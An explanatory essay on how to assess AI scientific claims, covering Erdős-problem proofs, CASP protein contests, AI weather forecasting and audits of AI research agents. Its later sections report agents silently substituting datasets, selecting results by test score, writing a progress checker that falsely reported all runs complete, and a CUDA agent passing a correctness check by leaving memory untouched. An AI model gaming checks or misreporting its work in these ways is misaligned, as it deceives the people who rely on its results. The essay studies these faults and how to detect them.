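Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team of Google DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians, ran the research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that were still marked open. Aletheia is based on Google's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a checker that reads its proofs and rejects those that look wrong. People then graded the remaining proofs.

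| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI checker | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct answers to the wrong question. In many of these cases, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia, which had not seen the website's conventions, used the unintended one. Sometimes the problem was misstated. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as Erdős had stated it in a 1995 paper, but outside experts told the team that this statement was flawed and that he had meant a different problem.

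Nine of the 13 remaining problems had already been solved. Aletheia identified published solutions to five and produced its own proofs for the other four before the team found the earlier solutions. The last four answers seemed to be new, although two settled only part of a problem and a third followed immediately from published results. The team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself. Mathematicians working with AI later expanded the most substantial one, on problem 1051, into a paper.

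Because the team reported all its attempts, a reader can calculate success rates:

*correct answers to the intended problem = 13 ÷ 700 ≈ 1.9%*

*apparently new answers = 4 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.6%*

People did not grade the 488 answers that the AI checker rejected, so Aletheia may have solved a few more problems than this.

The number of answers counted as new fell from a high of nine as people found earlier solutions in the literature, though the proofs themselves held up. When Feng and colleagues published the study in January 2026, they reported five new answers and eight known ones. A February version moved problem 935 to the known group, leaving four new and nine known. Because a novelty check can't prove that a result is new, they describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. They think mathematicians may have found the remaining four answers years ago and not considered them worth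 publishing.

They also explain why AI results on Erdős problems so often turn out to be already known, which rarely happens with results by people. Many of the solutions are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them. An obscure open problem is therefore a weak baseline for measuring mathematical ability, since it may have stayed open only because few people tried it.

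### Subconscious plagiarism

An AI system that writes out a proof without citing anyone may not have worked it out itself. Language models learn from text that includes mathematics papers, and they can reproduce an argument from one of those papers without indicating its source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism".

Aletheia seemed to rediscover four known results independently. The team read the logs of its reasoning and found no sign that it had taken the proofs from the published solutions. But the logs don't record what the model learned in training, either from those papers or from later work that used the same ideas. The proofs are evidence that Aletheia can do mathematics at that level only if it derived them rather than recalled them, and the finished proofs could look the same in both cases.

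Formal verification in a language such as Lean lets a computer check that every step of a proof is valid, but it can't show whether someone has already published the proof.

AI can also help catch false claims of novelty. Problem 333 briefly attracted attention on social media when people believed GPT-5.2 Pro had solved it. Feng and colleagues corrected them, because Aletheia had already found a published solution.

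### A list fixed in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a test designed to avoid many of these problems. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and his co-author is the Thomas Bloom who runs the Erdős website. They begin with four faults that the mathematician Terence Tao identified in the existing evidence on AI and research mathematics:

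1. Developers announce successes but not failures.
2. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost.
3. It is unclear how much mathematicians guided the AI.
4. It is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that researchers rarely test different models on the same problems.

Bloom had criticised the use of his full list as a test of AI because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For the new test he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. Each had to be interesting enough that a person's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and most had already received a lot of attention from mathematicians. A model passes only by proving or disproving the exact conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours, without human help or internet access,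 but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable (5 and 5.1) solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. They had tracked the model's spending using a cheaper model's prices because OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-6 Astra's. At the real prices, the third solution cost $405.

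They then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and reported these separately. Including the original run, it solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
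| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Networks that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number in such a set can be if the set has *n* numbers. Doubling each time gives a largest number equal to 50% of 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had reduced this to about 22%. Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed percentage above zero. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the percentage can be made arbitrarily small if the set is large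 enough.

The model failed on the other 63 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom made two to five complete attempts on each of 56 of these, 172 in all, and all failed. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find the right argument and still fail to write it in Lean. But even a solution to a well-known problem may be a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and experts may need time to recognize this.

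The choice of problems also affects what a success means. In the DeepMind project that solved 9 of 353 formal statements, the nine came from seven Erdős problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those seven unambiguously resolved. They also describe First Proof, a project that uses a different method to prevent models from copying published answers. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have already solved but whose proofs have never been published or posted online. For 7 of the 10 problems in the second round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems. Those problems are certain to be solvable, which also makes them easier than problems that no one has solved.

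### Famous problems solved in 2026

The absence of a known solution to an obscure problem is weak evidence that the problem is hard. When a problem is famous, specialists would very probably have noticed a published solution, and many of them have tried to solve it themselves. Their decades of failed attempts are a strong baseline. AI systems solved several such problems during 2026, and the weak-baseline objection does not apply to those results.

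The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an AI system had disproved the conjecture. The mathematician Devlin called it a real discovery that a leading journal would have published if a person had made it. Bloom, who had rejected Weil's claim seven months earlier, describes this and two other AI solutions to famous Erdős problems as a watershed.

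Polynomial formulas use only addition and multiplication, and they can be used to move the points of a space. Under the Jacobian conjecture, if such formulas pass a standard test showing that they never flatten the space, even at the smallest scale, then other polynomial formulas can reverse them. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said it had been found using Claude Fable 5.

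A conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009 implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that most experts already doubted that such an advantage existed. But the conjecture remained unproven, and an attempted proof that Aaronson had discussed in 2019 turned out to be wrong. David Turturean found a proof in 2026 using a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model, according to Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*.

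The VP ≠ VNP conjecture, from the late 1970s, is about the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table. Their formulas are the same except that some terms of the determinant have minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, and the conjecture states that no comparably fast method can calculate the permanent by addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later that day. Both proofs show that the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent must eventually exceed any fixed power of the table's width *n*. They don't show that it must grow as fast as 2ⁿ, which is roughly the number of steps the best known method needs.

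### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 seem to appear at irregular intervals, but mathematicians can predict how common they are on average. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the actual number of primes never differs too much from this prediction. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean.

Nobody could have overlooked an accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

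Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers had failed because they addressed the wrong question. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers ruled out this error in Alpöge's proof within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

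The choice of problem also matters, because a sceptic of earlier successes could suspect that AI developers had tried many famous problems and announced only the few that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that this doesn't explain the Riemann hypothesis result because people had been naming that problem as the crucial test for decades. The argument is good, since a problem named in advance serves much the same purpose as Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed list.

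In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, certain solutions of an equation, called zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and the attempt raised the figure to 67.2%.

### Human help, cost and failed attempts

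A strong baseline shows that a result is a real advance, but not how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Alpöge is an expert who had hoped since student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes guiding Claude towards a combination of two ideas, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. The proof therefore shows what an expert with Claude could do in about six weeks, building on other recent AI work, but not what Claude could have done alone or with a less capable partner.

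The cost is also unclear. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used. OpenAI did give a figure, about $2,000 in total, for ten mathematical results it published on 1 August, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

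A figure like that can mislead if it covers only the attempts that worked. In Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments, the 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000:

*share of spending on successful attempts = 4,600 ÷ 220,000 ≈ 2%*

Information about failures is becoming slightly more common. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that it said solved 372 major open problems, including a manuscript that lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,720. Readers need this success rate to estimate the chance that AI will solve the next problem it is given, though a low rate doesn't make any of the proofs less valid.

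Mathematicians also need to work out which ideas in these proofs are new. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the October release, that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the unique games conjecture, one of the 372 results, found the citations in OpenAI's paper often irrelevant and confusing. That makes it hard to trace an idea to the person who first had it. Blanc and colleagues have started to identify the new ideas in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. They divided the argument into four main steps and discussed how each relates to earlier research.

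## Blind tests against strong methods: protein structure and weather

Biologists test protein predictions against structures that nobody has published yet. This avoids a problem in mathematics, where people can rarely be certain that a proof is new. Weather forecasters have a similar advantage, because nobody knows next week's temperatures when a forecast comes out. In both protein prediction and weather forecasting, AI competed with methods that specialists had been improving for decades, and it won on the main measures.

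### How CASP works

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a structure in the laboratory is slow, so researchers have long tried to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure:

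1. Laboratories tell CASP's organisers about structures they have not yet made public.
2. The organisers release only the sequences.
3. Teams submit their predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures.

Under CASP's rules (2026), assessors can't enter the part of the contest they judge, and the organisers publish every prediction and its scores.

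The usual measure for a single protein is GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position:

*GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4*

If the four percentages are 60, 80, 96 and 100, the score is 84. A perfect match scores 100.

### AlphaFold 2 and the runner-up

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network, in the 2020 contest. DeepMind's *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction With AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that, for the typical protein, the network's error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

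The runner-up was a strong baseline. Its developers chose their own settings and had the same sequences and deadline as DeepMind, so DeepMind could not have gained by running a rival method badly. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), by CASP's organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, says that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved" the problem for single proteins. The best 2020 predictions had a median GDT_TS above 90, and many were about as accurate as the laboratory measurements.

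### What later contests found

Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because errors in the measured structures leave little room for improvement. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly in 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold to them. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

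The 2024 contest also showed where AI was failing. On 42 targets involving RNA, a relative of DNA, deep learning did no better than traditional methods, and both did badly when no similar structure was available to copy. On small drug-like molecules attached to proteins, AlphaFold 3 beat a popular traditional program and every team in the contest. About half its predictions were accurate enough for a chemist to use, although most of the proteins were well-known drug targets with similar structures already on record. The teams did poorly at predicting how strongly the molecules would bind, and giving them the measured structures did not help.

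CASP's progress charts show the best prediction that any group made for each target. A biologist cannot select predictions this way in practice, because it requires already knowing the correct structure. In 2024 the best single group scored lower than this combined result and only slightly higher than AlphaFold 3.

For 2026, the organisers concentrated on areas where deep learning had yet to succeed, such as antibodies attached to their targets. The results came out around the start of a conference in Rome on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and Tianjin's national supercomputing centre came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system generates candidate structures with several prediction programs and selects the best. The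 article gives rankings but no scores, so it doesn't show how much closer antibody predictions have come to laboratory accuracy.

### How AI weather models are scored

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many meteorologists consider the best physics-based forecasting system. The system estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations and an earlier forecast, then solves equations of motion and heat to calculate how it will change. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather. Once trained, such a model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, though most still take their starting conditions from a physics-based system.

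Researchers compare the two on the same dates, places and forecast lengths. A common measure is the root mean square error:

*error = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)*

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared 2020 forecasts from three AI models with those from HRES, ECMWF's detailed single forecast. GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three predicted wind speed better than HRES at nearly all lead times.

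This comparison was less blind than CASP. ECMWF issued its 2020 forecasts before the weather happened, while the AI developers built their models afterwards and chose to keep 2020 out of the training data. The AI models also had a small advantage because their starting conditions drew on observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's official start, compared with three hours for HRES.

Daily use removes the first of these problems, because AI forecasts must then also be issued before the weather happens. ECMWF began running its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system in daily operations in February 2025. That July it added an AI ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. McGreivy put the gains in weather forecasting at up to 20% that year, but noted that the AI forecasts were less detailed.

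### Record-breaking weather

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the models on cases in 2020 when the temperature or wind at some point on land broke the local record for that month since 1979. Counting each point and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES forecast these better than all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Results for 2018 were similar.

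Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the networks and HRES were making different kinds of forecast. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES follows one possible course of the weather. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 34°C and a 10% chance of a record 40°C. The network predicts the average, 34.6°C, and so never predicts the record, while one run in ten of the physics model does.

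This explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but not why their errors were larger when records fell. In the example, the network misses a 40°C day by 5.4 degrees. A single run misses by 6 degrees nine times in ten and is otherwise exactly right, so its typical error is higher:

*√(0.9 × 6²) ≈ 5.7 degrees*

HRES's smaller errors on record days must therefore have another cause, and Zhang and colleagues may be right that these networks forecast poorly in conditions outside their training data.

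Newer AI models produce ensembles, which allows a fairer comparison. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational estimates of the atmosphere. The team also used a stronger baseline, the same physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical correction for its usual errors. Many weather services make such corrections before issuing a forecast.

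| Ensemble | Overall error, three days ahead | Error in predicting heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Baseline | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% |

The choice of baseline makes a large difference here too. Compared with the corrected ensemble, WeatherNext 2's advantage in overall error is about half as large:

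*1 − (0.75 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 13%*

WeatherGen's lead falls from 17% to about 3%. Both models keep a clearer lead in predicting heat records, at about 12% and 8%. The correction alone matched both models on the share of records that the whole ensemble missed.

The result also depends on what counts as the actual temperature. ECMWF's operational estimates contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and its historical reconstruction, ERA5, contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting records three days ahead. They then scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. In that comparison, WeatherNext 2 beat the uncorrected ensemble by 10% on records three days ahead and WeatherGen beat it by 7%.

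So newer models have probably reversed the earlier finding for heat. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since improved its ensemble. Wind and cold records still need the same kind of test. AI models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones better but their intensity worse, according to slides by Zhang and colleagues. Sebastian Engelke, a member of Zhang's team, said in May 2026 that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable" (KIT's press release). Physics World reports that the team is now testing AI ensembles itself.

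### What makes these tests hard to inflate

When the answers are hidden, teams cannot tune a method to the test or repeat a run until it scores well. In CASP, a network also cannot have memorised the structure. A shared measure stops each team from choosing the one that makes its own method look best. Both safeguards weaken once the answers are public. For instance, Isomorphic Labs says its new system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark, which may be true, but the company chose which results to announce.

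The strength of the baseline matters as much as blind testing. Most of the AI teams in the fluid-equation review chose and ran the conventional solver themselves. But ECMWF's specialists run their own weather forecasting system every day, and CASP entrants run their own methods.

CASP publishes every entrant's score, so readers can see how many methods were tried and which ones failed. The 2024 contest had 110 groups, 200 methods and more than 128,000 submissions. Competitors have some ties to CASP. John Jumper of Google DeepMind sits on its scientific advisory board, and a forum post by boboviz (2025) relays a STAT report that the company would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year. Hidden answers and public scores limit any influence these ties could have on the results.

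### A common task framework for other sciences

Wyder and colleagues want to bring this kind of contest to machine learning for physics and engineering. In a common task framework, everyone receives the same training data and goals, and a referee scores their predictions on data they have not seen. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) explains why a referee is needed. Training a network twice can give similar errors on the training data but very different errors on the test data, so researchers who score their own models can keep the run with the lower test error.

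Wyder and colleagues began with two chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. The Lorenz system has three changing numbers, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a pattern that varies along a line. Each method receives twelve scores, for tasks such as short and long forecasts, removing noise and learning from little data. For most tasks the formula is:

*score = 100 × (1 − size of the error ÷ size of the true values)*

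A perfect prediction scores 100. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, predicting zero everywhere scores 0, which makes it a useful null model.

The team tested twelve widely cited methods on that equation, and seven had a lower average score than predicting zero. The best average was only 18.9, from reservoir computing, which trains only the last stage of a network and leaves the rest random. The same method scored 99.97 on short forecasts from clean data, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a paper that reported only that task. The Fourier neural operator, well known from fluid simulation, scored 69 on the same task but averaged −18.5 overall.

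These averages are harsh because the training sets were deliberately small, which handicaps large networks, and because one very bad score can outweigh several good ones. The team also ran all the methods itself. It did not include a conventional solver that is given the equation, so the results show how unevenly the methods perform, but not how they compare with a strong established method. A public contest on Kaggle, with hidden data on sea surface temperatures, still had no launch date in October 2025. According to Wyder and colleagues' slides, it will display each team's number of submissions to discourage repeated attempts at a lucky score.

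### Where a blind test is impossible

A blind test loses its value once its answers are public, so it needs a supply of new ones. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose AI agents the proteins from the 2024 CASP contest and barred them from using specialised neural networks. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. The second score suggests that the agent had not simply memorised the answers, but it could have learned related structures in training. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models rely mainly on recall. Unpublished structures would be a better test of this claim.

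Some questions have no single right answer for a blind test to hide. Many molecules switch between several shapes, and laboratories may have observed only some of those shapes. In 2024, one CASP prediction for a piece of RNA from HIV fell between two measured shapes. The organisers could not tell whether the prediction was wrong or showed a real shape that nobody had yet observed.

CASP also measures accuracy without accounting for how much computing power each team used. The Tianjin team adapted its programs to an exascale supercomputer, which can do about a billion billion calculations a second, so the team's ranking doesn't show what a rival could have done with the same machine. A contest also can't score usefulness where specialists don't agree on how to measure it, as with a new material that might suit several purposes.

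Open mathematical problems are the hardest to fit into this format, because the organisers have no answer to hide. The First Proof project avoids this problem only by using questions that its contributors have already solved.

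## Evaluating AI research agents

Contests such as CASP are fair partly because entrants don't choose the test or their rivals. A research agent, an AI system that carries out several stages of a research project without step-by-step human direction, may be evaluated on a test and against rivals that it or its developers chose. Weak baselines can therefore enter when developers compare their agent with people or other software, and when the agent itself picks the datasets, measures and rival methods for the papers it writes.

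### Four faults in agent-written papers

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results afterwards by their test scores.

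Language models' training data includes descriptions of most real datasets, so the team invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for example, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol) determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". The agents had to develop a method for predicting the label.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the team made 20 versions of the task at five levels of difficulty, gave them meaningless names and asked each system to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was an invented "best score so far", which was higher for easier versions. With this clue, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices were from the easiest level, compared with 18% without it. Agent Laboratory took the first four versions on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, and did not favour easy ones.

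To test for leakage, the team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method without leakage could not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made up its own, and in four of those it reported a test accuracy of 97% to 100%. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in 2 of 20 runs and mentioned neither in its papers.

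For the third fault, the team supplied two equally valid measures and added errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently picked the more favorable measure, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one measure whenever the instructions listed that measure first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead.

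Both systems selected results by test score. They rate their own experiments and carry the best one forward. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal.

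| System | Test scores | Chose the experiment with the best training and validation results | Chose the one with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82.0% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Selecting by test score favours lucky results, so the scores in the final paper will tend to be too high. The two systems ran on 2025 language models and the team tested only one invented task, so these rates may not apply to current agents. But the fault comes from showing test scores to the part of the system that makes the selection, so hiding the scores would remove it, while a better language model would not necessarily do so.

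### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect the faults. For each fault, they prepared 200 examples, half of which contained it. They planted some faults by hand because the agents had rarely or never committed them. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the agent's logs and code. The team recommends that journals require logs and code.

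An automatic audit would still raise many false alarms, because the detector also flagged 30% of the sound examples. Suppose that 10 of every 100 papers contain a particular fault. The detector would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90:

*share of warnings that are right = 8 ÷ (8 + 27) ≈ 23%*

That makes it useful for deciding which papers a person should check, but not for rejecting papers.

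### Agents that ignore their own evidence

*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that agents working on open research problems sometimes, without permission, run fewer experiments than required or use an easier comparison. In one case, an agent running on Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether it had finished all its experiments. It based the program on an incomplete schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs had never started.

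*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to identify a molecule. The agent retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the researchers annotated 619 tasks and found that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them and used contradictory evidence to change their output in only 26%. The study did not include agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

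*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested later agents, including some running on Claude Opus 5.5, by altering the data behind a question. When the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, agents in only 35% of runs said the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the expected answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents followed it in 61% of runs, but in 30% they kept the original answer and still got credit for it.

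Repeating a test without the data the agent is meant to analyse works like a null model. If the agent still gives the correct answer, its success on the original test is poor evidence that it analysed the data.

### Discovery in invented worlds

Another way to rule out recall is to test an agent on invented laws. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causality, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) gave an agent called Albert up to 24 hours to find the rules by running experiments with simulated instruments.

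Using GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the cause-and-effect rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every cause-and-effect rule but only two chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other worlds. So agents can discover some rules that they could not have memorised. Rowstron and Chadha did not test human scientists in the same worlds, so their results don't show whether three rules out of five is a good score.

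ARIA scored agents generously, counting only the best of three runs in each world. An agent with an independent, even chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 per run on average, but about 3.4 in the best of three. ARIA also deducted nothing for wrong rules, so an agent could gain by listing every rule it could think of. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, and Rowstron and Chadha had to block their access.

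ARIA also tested whether Albert's more elaborate features helped. In a second task, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, with a penalty for using many experiments. The team included a conventional optimiser built for the problem as a reference. Letting Albert write its own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs brought "surprisingly little automatic benefit", and some runs used up their time on programs too large for the computing limits. Similarly, in code evolution, simple sampling often matched a more complicated system.

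### The case against autonomous discovery

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that agents are already useful assistants but argue that their design keeps them from doing natural science alone. They give four main reasons:

1. People still choose the problem, and AI tools push them towards problems that are easy to measure.
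2. Agents learn from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge of a laboratory.
3. Training models to give answers that people prefer makes their ideas more alike.
4. Most benchmarks test single answers, while real research means changing course as results come in.

In one experiment, 12 models from four companies suggested new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, ten suggestions from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten suggestions from ten different models contained only 3.6. Asking several models therefore adds less variety than one might expect. The experiment compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether ten chemists would have been more original.

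The evidence for weak reasoning comes mainly from the study on ignored evidence, which shares two authors with this paper, Krishnan and Jablonka. That study shows how particular agents behaved, so it doesn't rule out that greater scale and better tools could fix the problem. Bisht and colleagues limit their claim to natural science, where experiments are slow and hard to interpret. They don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds.

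### The AI CUDA Engineer

When an agent writes software, another program usually checks the result, and the agent may find a way around that check. In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It rewrites kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard software package for neural networks.

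*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reported Sakana AI's claim that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. The median speed-up in the paper was much smaller, at 1.34 times across all 250 tasks. The abstract gave a median of 1.52 times, but this covered only the 186 tasks on which the agent's kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's.

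Outsiders soon found that some of the speed-ups were false. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a bug in the code and noted that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results. Sakana then apologised for the oversight and admitted that the agent had found a way to cheat.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common way for an agent's kernel to pass a correctness check without computing anything. The checker first runs the original PyTorch code, which leaves the correct answer in the computer's memory. The agent's kernel then gets the same piece of memory for its output, writes nothing and finishes almost instantly. The checker reads the old answer and accepts it. Developers can test for this loophole in advance by seeing whether the checker accepts a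 null model, a kernel that deliberately does nothing.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported results for a newer version of the agent in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Its average speed-up on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks fell from 3.13x to 1.49x after they removed the tasks with known flaws. Some cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch.

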